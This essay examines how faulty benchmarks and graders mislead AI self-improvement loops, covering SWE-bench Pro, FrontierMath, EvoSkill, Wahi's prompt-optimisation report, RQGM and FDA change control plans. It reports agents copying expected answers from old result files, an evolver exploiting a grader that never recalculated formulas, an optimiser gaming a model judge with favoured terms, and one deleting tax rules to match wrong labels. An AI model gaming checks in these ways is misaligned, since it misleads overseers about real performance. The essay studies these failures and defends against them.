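OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Those 286 then received two deeper reviews. In one, AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 broken (27.4 per cent of the public tasks). In the other, engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, but the 445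 unflagged tasks received no deeper review, so the real share could be higher.

The best model had scored 80.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, that model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10 per cent of the benchmark. It may have guessed or remembered what some tests required, but other tests were too lenient. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks was that the tests let incomplete work pass, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agents' review. The benchmark therefore rejected some correct work and accepted some incomplete work, and these errors would not simply cancel out in a loop, because the loop can exploit the lenient tests.

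OpenAI says the problem arose because developers had written the tests to check one specific change, often after long discussions with each other, and not to define every acceptable solution. According to The Decoder, OpenAI named no replacement this time, and the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June.

### Errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written and checked by expert mathematicians. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and it earns a point only if that answer matches the reference answer. If the reference answer is wrong, the benchmark marks correct answers as wrong and gives the point to any model that makes the same mistake as the problem's author.

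Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, once estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 problems needed correcting. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. After a human review, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the numbers of corrected and removed problems, which come to 42 per cent of the original 350:

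| Part of the benchmark | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

Checking such a problem can mean solving it, which takes a specialist hours or days. By 2026, models could do some of that work, which may partly explain the jump from 5 to 42 per cent. The two reviews may also have counted different things as errors.

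According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores across the board but left the models' rankings broadly similar. The old version had therefore understated the models' abilities but still compared them fairly well. This is somewhat reassuring for improvement loops, which depend on comparisons. But a loop compares a candidate with a close relative, and the two may differ on only a few items, so one or two wrong reference answers can decide the result.

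Faulty items also matter more as a system improves. Suppose a tenth of a test's items are impossible to pass honestly. If a system solves half of the sound items, the faulty ones account for 18 per cent of its failures. Once it solves 95 per cent of the sound items, they account for 69 per cent, so most of the points it can still gain come from satisfying faulty items.

### A spreadsheet grader that did not recalculate

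The errors in these benchmarks came to light through audits. In an earlier version of EvoSkill v2, the optimiser found one first.

*EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026) describes a loop that writes "skills", folders of instructions that an agent opens when a task needs them. A solver agent attempts the tasks, and an evolver agent reads records of those attempts and rewrites the skills. The solver's language model and harness stay the same.

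The user supplies the data, the grader and a description of the benchmark, which may include instructions for splitting the tasks. Before the evolver writes any skills, a third agent turns the description into a list that assigns every task to training, validation or test. The system then freezes the list. Huang and colleagues use a separate agent for this because an evolver that controlled the split could raise its score by dropping the test tasks it fails.

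The evolver works in its own container, an isolated software environment. The system gives it the training attempts, their scores, earlier sets of skills and a folder of reference material, but never the validation or test attempts or their scores. The reference folder is less secure, because the agent that fills it can read every task and the grader's code, and has only a written instruction to leave out the protected material. Huang and colleagues checked by hand that the agent had followed this instruction.

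None of this would correct a bad grader. The earlier version worked on SpreadsheetBench v2, a set of Excel-editing tasks. A workbook stores each formula together with the value it last produced. The benchmark's grader compared those stored values with a reference workbook but did not recalculate the formulas. The evolver wrote a skill instructing the solver to repair a formula's text and never recalculate it, so the score did not depend on what the new formula would produce.

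The evolver could have found this trick without reading the grader's code, because the training scores show which workbooks pass. A test on held-out workbooks would not have exposed it, because the same grader would have scored them.

Huang and colleagues now use a grader that recalculates every formula before comparing the workbooks. If the recalculation fails, the system records a grader failure instead of a score. Recalculation also revealed reference workbooks whose stored values did not match their own formulas. Removing these and other unusable tasks left 218 of 297. With the repaired grader, the solver passed 126 of 312 attempts on held-out tasks with the evolved skills and 81 with no skills. These figures are more trustworthy than the earlier version's scores because a formula now has to produce the right value.

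### A compliance agent that lost its tax rules

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-AS-A-JUDGE IS NOT AN ORACLE*, reports on several months of running loops that rewrite prompts for commercial use. The agents reviewed contracts, checked documents against legal policies and rated the quality of code. In many of the tests, a language model judged whether the agent had done well. Wahi sorts the failures into four classes and counts eleven, though the catalogue lists twelve:

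| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| biased judge | The judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that contained live passwords and silently discarded errors |
| faulty harness or metric | The scoring code gave unreadable replies a default rating of 3 |
| wrong ground truth | A data-conversion bug labelled violations as compliant |
| reward hacking | Agents copied the expected answers from old result files |

This is one practitioner's account. The systems are private, so nobody else can reproduce the results. All the systems used one family of models, and each pass rate comes from a single run on 9 to 100 cases. The report shows that these failures can occur in commercial work, but not how common they are.

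On a 47-case contract test, agents with access to the file system found saved results from earlier runs and copied the expected answers word for word, scoring 100 per cent. The same instructions scored 68.1 per cent, or 32 cases, in a clean sandbox without file tools. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because removing the tools can also hinder honest work. In one run without tools, Wahi found that four cases timed out because the prompt required the agent to read a file it could no longer open.

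A mistake in the test revealed the cheating. One case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop in the contract's opening as a fatal violation. No sensible reviewer would do that, so an agent that passed this case must have seen the answer.

The wrong labels did more lasting damage. Human reviewers had marked contract clauses as acceptable or not, and a program converted their feedback into labels by searching each record for a particular piece of text. If the text was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. It therefore labelled an agreement compliant that lacked its legally required tax clauses.

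The agent flagged the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted this as a false alarm. To correct this apparent fault, the optimiser deleted the tax-compliance rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job. No component had altered the test or read hidden answers, and locking the label file would have kept the wrong label in place.

A default value caused a similar problem in an early prototype that tuned a judge of code quality. The optimiser replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder, so the judge returned text that the scoring code could not read, and the code gave every project the default rating of 3. Human ratings clustered closer to 3 than the original judge's ratings did, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the gate accepted the broken prompt. Recording a failure instead of a number,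 as the repaired spreadsheet grader does, would have prevented this.

### Checks that a model judge cannot override

Wahi concludes that a model judge should advise the loop while fixed code has the final say. Each proposed change to a prompt goes through three steps:

1. Code checks its form. The change may normally add one example and edit two instructions. It must not tell the agent to read files or run commands, and the prompt must still parse and ask for the same output format.
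2. A model called the Teacher reads the change and judges, among other things, whether it would help on unfamiliar cases.
3. The loop applies the change, reruns the training cases and keeps it only if the pass rate has not fallen.

The Teacher cannot overrule a rejection in step 1. The system also denies file access to the agents that propose and review changes, runs the evaluated agents in clean sandboxes, and holds out some cases when a test is large enough.

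These measures would prevent some of the failures that led to them. Agents in a clean sandbox have no old result files to copy, and the format check would probably have caught the placeholder. But the deletion of the tax rules could have passed every mechanical check, because it might take only one or two edits, adds no examples and leaves the prompt working. In step 3, the pass rate would rise because the wrong label rewards the deletion. Held-out cases from the same conversion program could contain the same error.

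The Teacher, whose judgement Wahi relies on least, was the only component in the loop that might have noticed the mistake, since a language model may know that tax clauses are mandatory. But it judges each change against the failures the change is meant to fix, and here the supposed failure was the agent's correct warning.

Step 3 also depends more on model judges than the name "deterministic" suggests. In the contract tests with free-form answers, a model decides whether each case passes. Code then compares the two pass rates but can't correct the model's verdicts. In one run, the optimiser learned to begin every explanation with terms that made the judge more likely to pass it. Step 3 would accept that change, which raised the pass rate for reasoning from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent without making the agent better at finding defects.

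Over about 50 rounds, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals. Six came in step 3, after both the code and the Teacher had approved the change. One of those changes had cut the pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent, so rerunning the cases prevented harm. But the total overstates how well the checks worked. Two rejections arose because the optimiser's instructions allowed three new examples while the code allowed one. The total also includes the placeholder incident, which, Wahi says elsewhere, only a human audit caught.

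Wahi now plants an impossible case in each test, and a perfect score triggers an investigation. This can reveal that answers were copied, even by a route nobody predicted, but it doesn't help with wrong labels. Wahi also has to keep the planted case out of the failures that the optimiser reads. Otherwise, the optimiser could add a rule about full stops to pass it, just as it deleted the tax rules to match a wrong label.

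### Who may correct the test

Isolation ensures that a score comes from the intended test, but not that the test is correct. Someone outside the loop therefore has to be able to change the test. Agents can help find errors, as they did in the reviews of SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath, where people made the final decisions.

Letting the optimiser correct the tests would bring back the problem that isolation solved. The compliance agent was right about the tax clauses, but if it could change their label, it could also relabel every case it failed. A person can check the tax law to tell whether the label or the agent is wrong.

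Some evaluators are harder to correct than a label. Wahi rewrote the scoring guide for the code-quality judge four times, and its agreement with the reference ratings never rose above the original 46.3 per cent. The best-performing change was asking the judge to give its reasons before its score, which raised agreement to 51.9 per cent, or three more of the 54 projects. A model had supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 projects.

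Which items people recheck also matters. Suppose the leaf team's pathologist mislabelled 30 of the 1,000 test photographs, and the classifier is right on 90 per cent of leaves, whether or not the label is right. A second pathologist who rechecks only the photographs where the classifier and the label disagree would look at about 124 and find 27 of the wrong labels. The other three would be counted as correct answers, because the classifier made the same mistake as the first pathologist. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well would help estimate how many such errors remain.

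After correcting FrontierMath, Epoch AI rescored a selection of earlier models, according to backlist. An improvement loop has more to redo. If the correction comes during a run, the loop needs rules for switching evaluators. It should also rescore the candidates it rejected, because it may have discarded the best ones if the test failed correct work. It can do this only if it kept them. AlphaEvolve's database, for example, can keep low-scoring programs.

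## Evaluators that are revised under fixed rules

When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, people decided what to change and then rescored earlier models. In the summer of 2026, two groups described loops that revise their own evaluators as they run. Both loops keep a smaller part fixed, a set of trusted examples used to decide which new evaluators are acceptable.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluator drift, a change in the criteria for judging updates, from selection distortion, which a biased evaluator can cause even when its criteria stay fixed. Freezing the evaluator prevents drift but leaves any distortion in place, as with the wrong label that made the compliance agent lose its tax rules. Revising the evaluator can remove the distortion but brings back drift.

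### How much of a gain comes from the evaluator

Suppose system A scored 70 under the old evaluator. The team then changes the evaluator, and A's successor B scores 76 under the new one. That looks like a gain of six points, but when the team rescores A under the new evaluator, A gets 75:

$$76-70=\underbrace{(76-75)}_{\text{system}}+\underbrace{(75-70)}_{\text{evaluator}}=1+5.$$

The system accounts for one point of the increase and the evaluator for five. A gate that compared new scores with A's stored score of 70 would also accept a system that scored 73, even though it is worse than A under the new evaluator. If the new evaluator were stricter than the old one, the same comparison would make the gate reject real improvements.

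The split can depend on which evaluator the team uses for the comparison. If B scores 74 under the old evaluator, it is four points better than A by the old standard and one point better by the new. If B scores 68 under the old evaluator, it is worse than A by the old standard but still better by the new. Rescoring can't settle which system is better, so the team would need evidence from outside both evaluators, such as human judgements.

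Language-model judges are prone to this problem. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out that the same answers can get different scores if the judge changes. This might happen by accident if a team uses a commercial model as a judge and the supplier updates it. Rescoring takes fairly little compute if the team has kept A's answers, because only the judge has to run again.

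### Metrics built from small fault detectors

Some tasks have no evaluator to begin with. A company that wants an agent to write better market reports may have a few reports that experts have assessed, but no program that can grade new ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, propose evolving the metric and the agent's skills together. (Xing Zhang, the first author, is not the Jenny Zhang who led Hyperagents.)

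Their method, Double Ratchet, builds the metric from small detectors that each look for one kind of drawback in an output. For market reports, one detector might flag figures without a source and another might flag figures that contradict each other. The metric loop has four parts:

1. It searches for combinations of detectors, adding, revising and retiring detectors as it goes.
2. It favours combinations that agree with a reference set of ten trusted items.
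3. It also favours combinations that fit a consensus about outputs nobody has labelled.
4. An audit checks the result against a separate set of trusted items, the held-out anchor, which the search never reads.

A second loop uses this metric to decide which skills the agent should keep. Because the metric consists of small checks, people can inspect it more easily than a model that only returns a grade.

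Zhang and colleagues tested the method on short programs, business database queries, and reports with no reference answer. For comparison, they ran the same skill loop with ground truth or the best available rubric (scoring guide) as the evaluator. On held-out tasks, the improvement with the evolved metric was 88 to 110 per cent of the improvement in the comparison runs. Chance or an imperfect comparison rubric could produce a figure above 100 per cent, so such a figure doesn't show that the metric was better than ground truth.

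### What ten items can establish

Ten items give only a rough estimate of a metric's accuracy. If a pass-or-fail metric chosen in advance matches all ten labels, its true rate of agreement could still be as low as 74 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. If one metric is right 80 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent, and their errors are independent, the less accurate one will match at least as many of the ten labels as the other in about 38 per cent of comparisons.

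A perfect match is even less informative when it is found by searching through many metrics. A metric that tosses a coin for each label has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten, so among 1,000 such metrics there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one does. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also assembles metrics for tasks with little data, describes fewer than 100 pieces of feedback as enough, and ten labels are few even by that standard.

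Ten items can, however, rule out a useless metric. When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards tied to the anchor, the search collapsed into what they call a vacuous detector. For example, a detector that never finds a fault could fit a consensus perfectly if the other detectors also stopped finding faults, but it would get five of the ten reference items wrong if five were faulty. Removing the process that adds and retires detectors did not cause a collapse, so the trusted examples mattered more for safety than the details of the search.

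The results on held-out programs and queries are better evidence for the metric than its agreement with ten items, because those tasks have ground truth. The loop went wrong on the reports, which are harder to assess. The evolved skills exploited the report rubric until an independent judge caught the problem, and a single detector then fixed it. Afterwards, a judge with knowledge of the task preferred the evolved reports to the originals in 77 per cent of the pairs it decided. If it left many pairs undecided, the share of all pairs would be noticeably lower.

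The repair also made the judge slightly less independent, because the agent then improved against a metric that had been changed in response to the judge's finding. A few such repairs probably do little harm, but repairing the metric after every audit would in effect train the agent against the judge.

### One cycle of the Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RQGM, that revises its evaluator less often and under a more explicit rule. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too. RQGM builds on Hyperagents, which kept its evaluator fixed. The group complains that a fixed test becomes "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past" (quoted in University of Cambridge, *The Red Queen hypothesis*, 2026).

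RQGM relies on the fact that there is sometimes a ground truth for judging work but not for producing it. No benchmark can measure whether a newly written scientific paper is good, but human reviewers have accepted or rejected many existing papers. The system can test an AI reviewer against those decisions, which serve as the fixed reference, and then use the reviewer to score an AI writer.

Each entry in RQGM's archive is a workspace that contains a writer, a reviewer and a meta-agent that edits the code of all three. People fix the code that runs the search and records the scores. A cycle, which the researchers call an epoch, goes like this:

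1. The loop freezes the current reviewer.
2. It creates edited copies of workspaces and tests their writers. The frozen reviewer accepts or rejects each paper.
3. Meanwhile, it tests the reviewers in those workspaces on papers with known human decisions.
4. At a checkpoint, it compares the frozen reviewer with the challengers on those decisions. The highest cautious estimate wins, and a tie keeps the current reviewer.
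5. If a challenger wins, the loop freezes it and erases every score that depended on the old reviewer. It keeps the workspaces, the papers and all other scores.
6. The next epoch starts, and the new reviewer rescores old papers when the search needs them.

The cautious estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta distribution, $\text{Beta}(1+S,\,1+F)$, where $S$ is the number of correct decisions and $F$ the number of wrong ones. A challenger that is right on 9 out of 10 papers gets about 0.64. A current reviewer that is right on 80 out of 100 gets about 0.73 and is kept, so a short lucky run isn't enough to replace the current reviewer.

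The rule ignores how well the writers score under each reviewer, which removes an obvious incentive to favor lenient reviewers. *DecoEvo* (2026) describes another system that evolves an agent's skills and its scoring guide together. It explains that a loop that picks the guide by the agent's current score can appear to make progress by choosing a guide that is easier to satisfy.

Iacob and colleagues prove a simple bound on what a replacement can lose. Let $Q(e)$ be the true accuracy of evaluator $e$ on the anchor. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the true value and the loop picks the highest estimate, then

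$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta.$$

With errors of up to 3 points, a new reviewer can be at most 6 points worse than the old one. This bound covers only accuracy on the anchor. The loop also uses the same validation items at every checkpoint, so it could gradually overfit them. A separate test set that the search never uses can reveal this afterwards.

### Why the system erases old scores

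RQGM addresses evaluator drift by erasing the old scores. In the earlier example, it would delete A's 70 and compare A and B only under the new evaluator. In a control experiment that kept the old scores, replacing the evaluator barely changed the ranking of the agents, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between the old and new rankings. With erasure, the correlation settled well below 1. These results show that a new evaluator has little influence if the old scores remain, but not that the new ranking is better.

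Deleting a score also removes a number that people need to work out how much of a gain came from the evaluator. The loop could instead move old scores to an archive that the search doesn't read.

Rescoring takes computing time, so RQGM spaces its checkpoints progressively further apart. If the gap doubles each time, a run of 1,000 evaluations needs at most 2,000 rescorings, whereas replacing the evaluator after every evaluation could require about 500,000. In a blog post about the system, Iacob and colleagues say the spacing also lets later, better evaluators guide the search for longer. But a bad late replacement would also last longer, because the final epoch can cover half of the run.

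### What the group measured

The comparison system, HGM-H, uses the same kind of search but keeps its evaluators frozen. These are the main held-out results that Iacob and colleagues report for each system in four kinds of work:

| Work | Fixed evaluator | RQGM | Final scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks (DeepSWE, low reasoning effort) | 75.0% | 82.1% | software tests |
| Programming exercises (Polyglot) | 69.9% | 71.7% | software tests |
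| Scientific papers, acceptance rate | 21.8% | 40.5% | four AI reviewers |
| Olympiad proofs, mean mark out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | three AI graders |

In the two programming domains, fixed software tests remained part of the evaluation, and a revised code reviewer provided an additional assessment. The results therefore suggest that a changing evaluator can usefully supplement a fixed one, but not that it can replace one. Both DeepSWE searches ran their coders on GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. The two scores at that setting correspond to 23 and 21 tasks out of 28, or the same proportions of a larger set. If there were only 28 tasks, a difference of two could easily be chance. At high effort the gap was smaller: RQGM's coder scored 85.7 per cent and the other scored 82.1. On Polyglot the scores were close, but the fixed-evaluator search used 1.35 to 1.72 times as many tokens.

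Paper writing showed the largest improvement. The best RQGM writer used about five times as many search tokens as the comparison writer, but another reached 38.8 per cent with nearly the same number as the comparison writer. One of the four AI reviewers came from RQGM itself, but the average still rises from 25.7 to 43.7 per cent without it, so that reviewer doesn't explain the whole improvement. The writers became better at satisfying several AI reviewers, but no human reviewed the papers, so it is unclear whether the papers themselves were better.

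In the proof experiment, the choice of grader matters more. RQGM's best prover averaged 4.33, against 4.07 for IMO25, a hand-designed prover. Without RQGM's own grader on the panel, the lead disappeared, with averages of 4.03 and 4.08. RQGM's prover still beat the fixed-evaluator system, which averaged 3.60 on that smaller panel. The standard errors on the full panel are about 0.4, so even the larger differences are uncertain. IMO25 also earned full marks more often, on 55.0 per cent of proofs compared with 48.3 per cent for RQGM's prover.

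In a fifth experiment, the researchers changed the task instead of the evaluator. Agents wrote reward functions for a four-legged robot learning to walk, and the robot faced larger and larger obstacles in later epochs. On the held-out task of jumping, the average score was 0.365 with the obstacles and 0.306 when the walking task stayed the same. The robot jumped in all five runs with obstacles and in three of the five without.

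In the blog post, Iacob and colleagues call their findings early results from short runs. They expect the benefit to grow as agents face a longer series of stricter evaluators, but say they have not yet tested this at scale.

### A reviewer that was too lenient with AI papers

A reviewer can judge human-written papers accurately and still misjudge papers written by an agent. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Its accuracy on the anchor couldn't reveal this difference, because the anchor records decisions about human work.

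Iacob and colleagues responded by adding a second objective. After each replacement, the loop collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted, then rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 29 to 31 per cent of AI-written papers and 32 per cent of human-written ones. Its accuracy on human-written papers was 80 per cent, lower than the lenient reviewer's.

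Human reviewers had accepted half of the papers in that dataset. The figures imply that the new reviewer rejected nearly two in five of those accepted papers and accepted almost none of the rest. It became equally strict with both groups partly by being too strict with human authors.

No one checked whether the AI-written papers deserved rejection either. The method assumes the old reviewer was wrong every time it accepted one, although some may have been good. Equal acceptance rates would be correct only if the two groups of papers were equally good. The second objective also means that the rule for choosing reviewers changes during the run, because the papers to reject come from earlier epochs.

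### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Gong and colleagues survey safety in systems that change over many rounds. They call for independent verification and authorisation of updates, records of where each change came from, and a means of recovery. They say changes to the evaluator must also be tracked as part of the system, and warn that revising an evaluator with outputs it helped to select may reinforce its blind spots. RQGM could have a related problem, since 83 to 90 per cent of accepted edits in its programming runs changed code shared by the coder and the reviewer. Editing this code can improve both, but could also harm both in the same way.

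**Separate evaluators for selection and safety.** Gong and colleagues recommend security checks when the loop selects a candidate, followed by independent tests of the updates it accepts. Double Ratchet's independent judge is one real case of a separate evaluator catching a problem.

*Beneath the Diff* (2026) uses three separate measures in its experiments. The loop improves against one measure, the gate uses a second every ten rounds, and no component reads the third. The proposer never sees the second measure's scores, and it receives a standard notice without numbers if a candidate fails. If scores rose on the second measure but not on the third, that would suggest the gate was leaking information. These experiments and those of Double Ratchet examine the quality of ordinary work, so they don't show how well separate safety evaluators would hold up.

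**Keeping earlier tests.** Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen* reports an experiment with Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer. Language models wrote the programs, and each new program had to defeat a growing set of earlier opponents. The strategies became more general over time. This supports keeping old tests. However, the game's rules determine who wins, so the retained tests can't contain wrong labels like those found in FrontierMath.

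**Additions only.** A stricter rule lets a loop add tests but never remove them. The leaf team could add 200 photographs taken in fields to its original 1,000 and report both scores. The score on the original photographs would stay comparable throughout the run, but mislabelled photographs would also stay in the test, so the team would need an exception for corrections. RQGM discards the old reviewer, so its results don't show whether this rule would work better.

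RQGM replaces reviewers automatically, so its results don't show whether human approval would help. Approval would take little time, because a run of 1,000 evaluations has only about ten checkpoints if the gap between them doubles each time. Before each replacement, a person could read some of the papers on which the old and new reviewers disagree.

Ren and colleagues trace the idea of undoing a system's changes to itself to the success-story algorithm of the 1990s, which backtracked through those changes and undid any that had not led to faster long-term gains in reward. Undoing a bad evaluator is harder, because the agents it selected remain in the archive and later agents may descend from them.

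### Has the fixed part only moved?

One objection is that neither system removes the fixed evaluator. Double Ratchet relies on its reference items and anchor, while RQGM depends on human decisions and a replacement rule. If those are wrong, the loop will produce evaluators that are wrong in the same way. Iacob and colleagues concede much of this, writing that the anchor stops the evaluation from drifting but also limits it to what the anchor can already measure.

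The usual reply is that a smaller fixed part is easier to check, which is a good argument when the fixed part is in fact small. If a careful expert mislabels 2 per cent of items, a set of ten has an 82 per cent chance of containing no errors, while a set of 1,000 will contain about 20. A second expert who checks independently and makes mistakes at the same rate would miss only 1 error in 50. This second check takes an afternoon for ten short items but could take weeks for 1,000.

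But each item in a small set matters more. One wrong label among 1,000 test photographs changes a score by at most 0.1 percentage points. In a set of ten reference items, it is a tenth of what the metric has to match, and the loop may build a detector from it that misjudges every similar output. Ten correct items can still leave out an important fault, and rechecking them won't reveal it. RQGM's anchor also isn't especially small, and its labels are decisions about papers on which human reviewers often disagree.

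The replacement rule is easier to defend. It takes about ten lines in the group's simplified code, and checking that it compares evaluators on the anchor and erases the right scores is easier than inspecting every version of a reviewer. This check wouldn't prevent the problem with the lenient reviewer, because the rule worked as intended but the anchor contained no AI-written papers. To fix that, people would have to judge a sample of the agents' latest work at each checkpoint and add it to the anchor. The anchor would then grow during the run, but only people could change it.

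## Medical devices whose permitted changes are approved in advance

RQGM's designers wrote the rule for replacing a reviewer before the run started. US law takes a similar approach to updates of medical software. When a manufacturer first applies to sell a device, it can include a plan that describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each change must pass. It may then make those changes without applying again, provided they pass the tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls this a predetermined change control plan.

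The plan resembles an improvement loop. The listed changes correspond to the editable region, patient data that the developers never see to the held-out set, and the pass marks to the acceptance gate. But the manufacturer runs the tests, and the FDA does not review the results before each release. The protection therefore depends more on legal penalties and records than on software.

### Locked and adaptive algorithms

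The FDA has traditionally reviewed a device at one point in time and expected it to stay largely the same afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA distinguished locked algorithms, which do not change during use, from adaptive ones, which keep learning from new data. An adaptive algorithm can come to differ from the version the FDA reviewed, according to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*. Locking prevents this, but the manufacturer may then need a new application for every significant improvement.

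Healthcare Dive reports that the same 2019 paper introduced the idea of change control plans. A device doesn't have to learn by itself to have one, because the manufacturer can retrain the model on its own computers, test the result and send out a new locked version. *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing medical AI after release, says that devices on the market are still generally locked.

### Section 515C

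Congress gave the plans a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. Most AI devices carry moderate risk, and their manufacturers instead use the 510(k) route, showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. A significant change would normally require a further application on either route, but section 515C removes that requirement for changes consistent with an authorised plan. The FDA also accepts plans on a third route, De Novo, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

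The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* requires a device to be safe and effective without any of its planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot get a weak device authorised by promising to improve it later.

Second, only the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan may serve as a predicate. Suppose the FDA clears a heart monitor that detects 90 per cent of emergencies, and later updates under its plan lower this to 88. A competitor must compare its own monitor with the 90 per cent version. Otherwise, small losses in performance could carry over from one company's device to the next without the FDA reviewing the updated version. The updated monitor can become a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later application.

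### The current guidance

The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), on 18 August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises it for manufacturers. According to The FDA Group, the revision removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. A plan still has the same three parts as in the December 2024 version (FDA, 2024), which explains each part in detail and works through six hypothetical devices.

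The guidance is only advice, so a manufacturer may propose a different approach that meets the law. An authorised plan is stricter, and a manufacturer that makes a significant change outside its plan will probably need to submit a new application before releasing the change. Selling the changed device without a required application can be illegal, and the FDA may seize the device or seek a court order.

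**Planned modifications.** The first part lists each change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These may improve accuracy by retraining on new data, add compatible equipment, or adapt the device to a group of patients within the population it already serves. The manufacturer must also state how often it expects to release updates, whether software or people will install them, and whether every device will receive the same version.

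The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, but suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries on what the software may change. Local updates are harder to check, because a device that adapts separately to each of 50 hospitals has 50 versions, and a small hospital may have too few patients to test its version properly.

The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The FDA distinguishes training data, tuning data (used to choose among a few candidate models) and test data. Developers may not use the test data, which should generally come from several sites that did not supply the other two sets. This makes it harder for a model to pass by relying on features specific to one hospital, as the leaf classifier might rely on the pathologist's grey table.

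The protocol also fixes the reference standard, the FDA's term for the method that supplies the ground truth. If doctors supply the ground truth, the manufacturer must state how many take part, what they see and how it will settle their disagreements. The FDA also asks whether the doctors are likely to make the same errors as the model, since the test would count shared errors as correct answers.

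Each new version should be compared with both the original device and the latest version. If the plan lets each version score up to 3 points lower than the one before, five updates could lower accuracy by 15 points, even with no measurement error. Applying the same limit to the comparison with the original keeps the total loss to 3 points.

The third part, the **impact assessment**, describes the benefits and risks of each change alone, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. A heart monitor might work well after retraining or with a new sensor, but give false alarms with both changes, because the retraining data came only from the old sensor. The manufacturer writes this assessment before any update exists, so it is partly a prediction, and the tests in the protocol have to catch its errors.

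### Which changes need a new application

The law requires every change under a plan to stay within the device's intended use. The FDA generally applies the same limit to the "indications for use", which cover the conditions the device addresses and the patients it is for. Its hypothetical examples show how narrow the permission can be:

| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new application |
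|---|---|---|
| skin-lesion software for doctors | use with two more smartphones whose cameras meet the stated minimum | use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
| ventilator advice | retraining for patients with a particular disorder | the same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| shoulder ultrasound | better overall detection of abnormalities | a claim of better results in some of the children it already serves |
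| feeding-tube X-rays | better detection of misplaced tubes | detection of a collapsed lung |
| cancer imaging | faster processing with no unacceptable loss of accuracy | use on patients outside the intended population |

Some of the changes in the right-hand column could be improvements. The collapsed-lung detector is as accurate as the feeding-tube detector, and the children in the ultrasound example are already within the device's indications. The manufacturer must still submit a new application because the FDA has not reviewed the change or the method for testing it.

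The ventilator example shows a drawback of keeping the ground truth fixed. The manufacturer cannot use the agreed reference standard and has to substitute another, so its update falls outside the plan even though the plan lists the retraining. Similarly, a manufacturer that found a fault in its reference standard would probably need someone outside the company to review the correction first. But keeping the standard fixed also stops a company from choosing whichever standard makes its new model look best.

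Changes to the plan itself generally need a new application too, so a manufacturer can't use the plan to loosen its own pass marks.

### An update to a patient monitor

One of the FDA's examples is software for intensive care. It reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants fewer false alarms without a large loss of sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that set off the alarm. Its plan requires a significant fall in false alarms and limits how far sensitivity may drop below the original device's. An update goes through these steps:

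1. The manufacturer collects new patient data and keeps the test data away from the developers.
2. It retrains the model by the method in the plan.
3. It tests the new model against the agreed criteria.
4. If the model passes, the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users what has changed and releases the new version.
5. It records the change and monitors the device in use.

The FDA leaves the figures blank, so this example of how the gate works uses invented ones. Suppose the plan allows sensitivity to fall by up to 3 percentage points, and the test data contain 1,000 emergencies. The original model detects 900. The new one misses 40 of those but detects 30 that the original missed, for a total of 890. The measured loss is 1 point, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 0.6. Even a loss of 2.6 points is within the limit, so the new model passes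 this part of the test.

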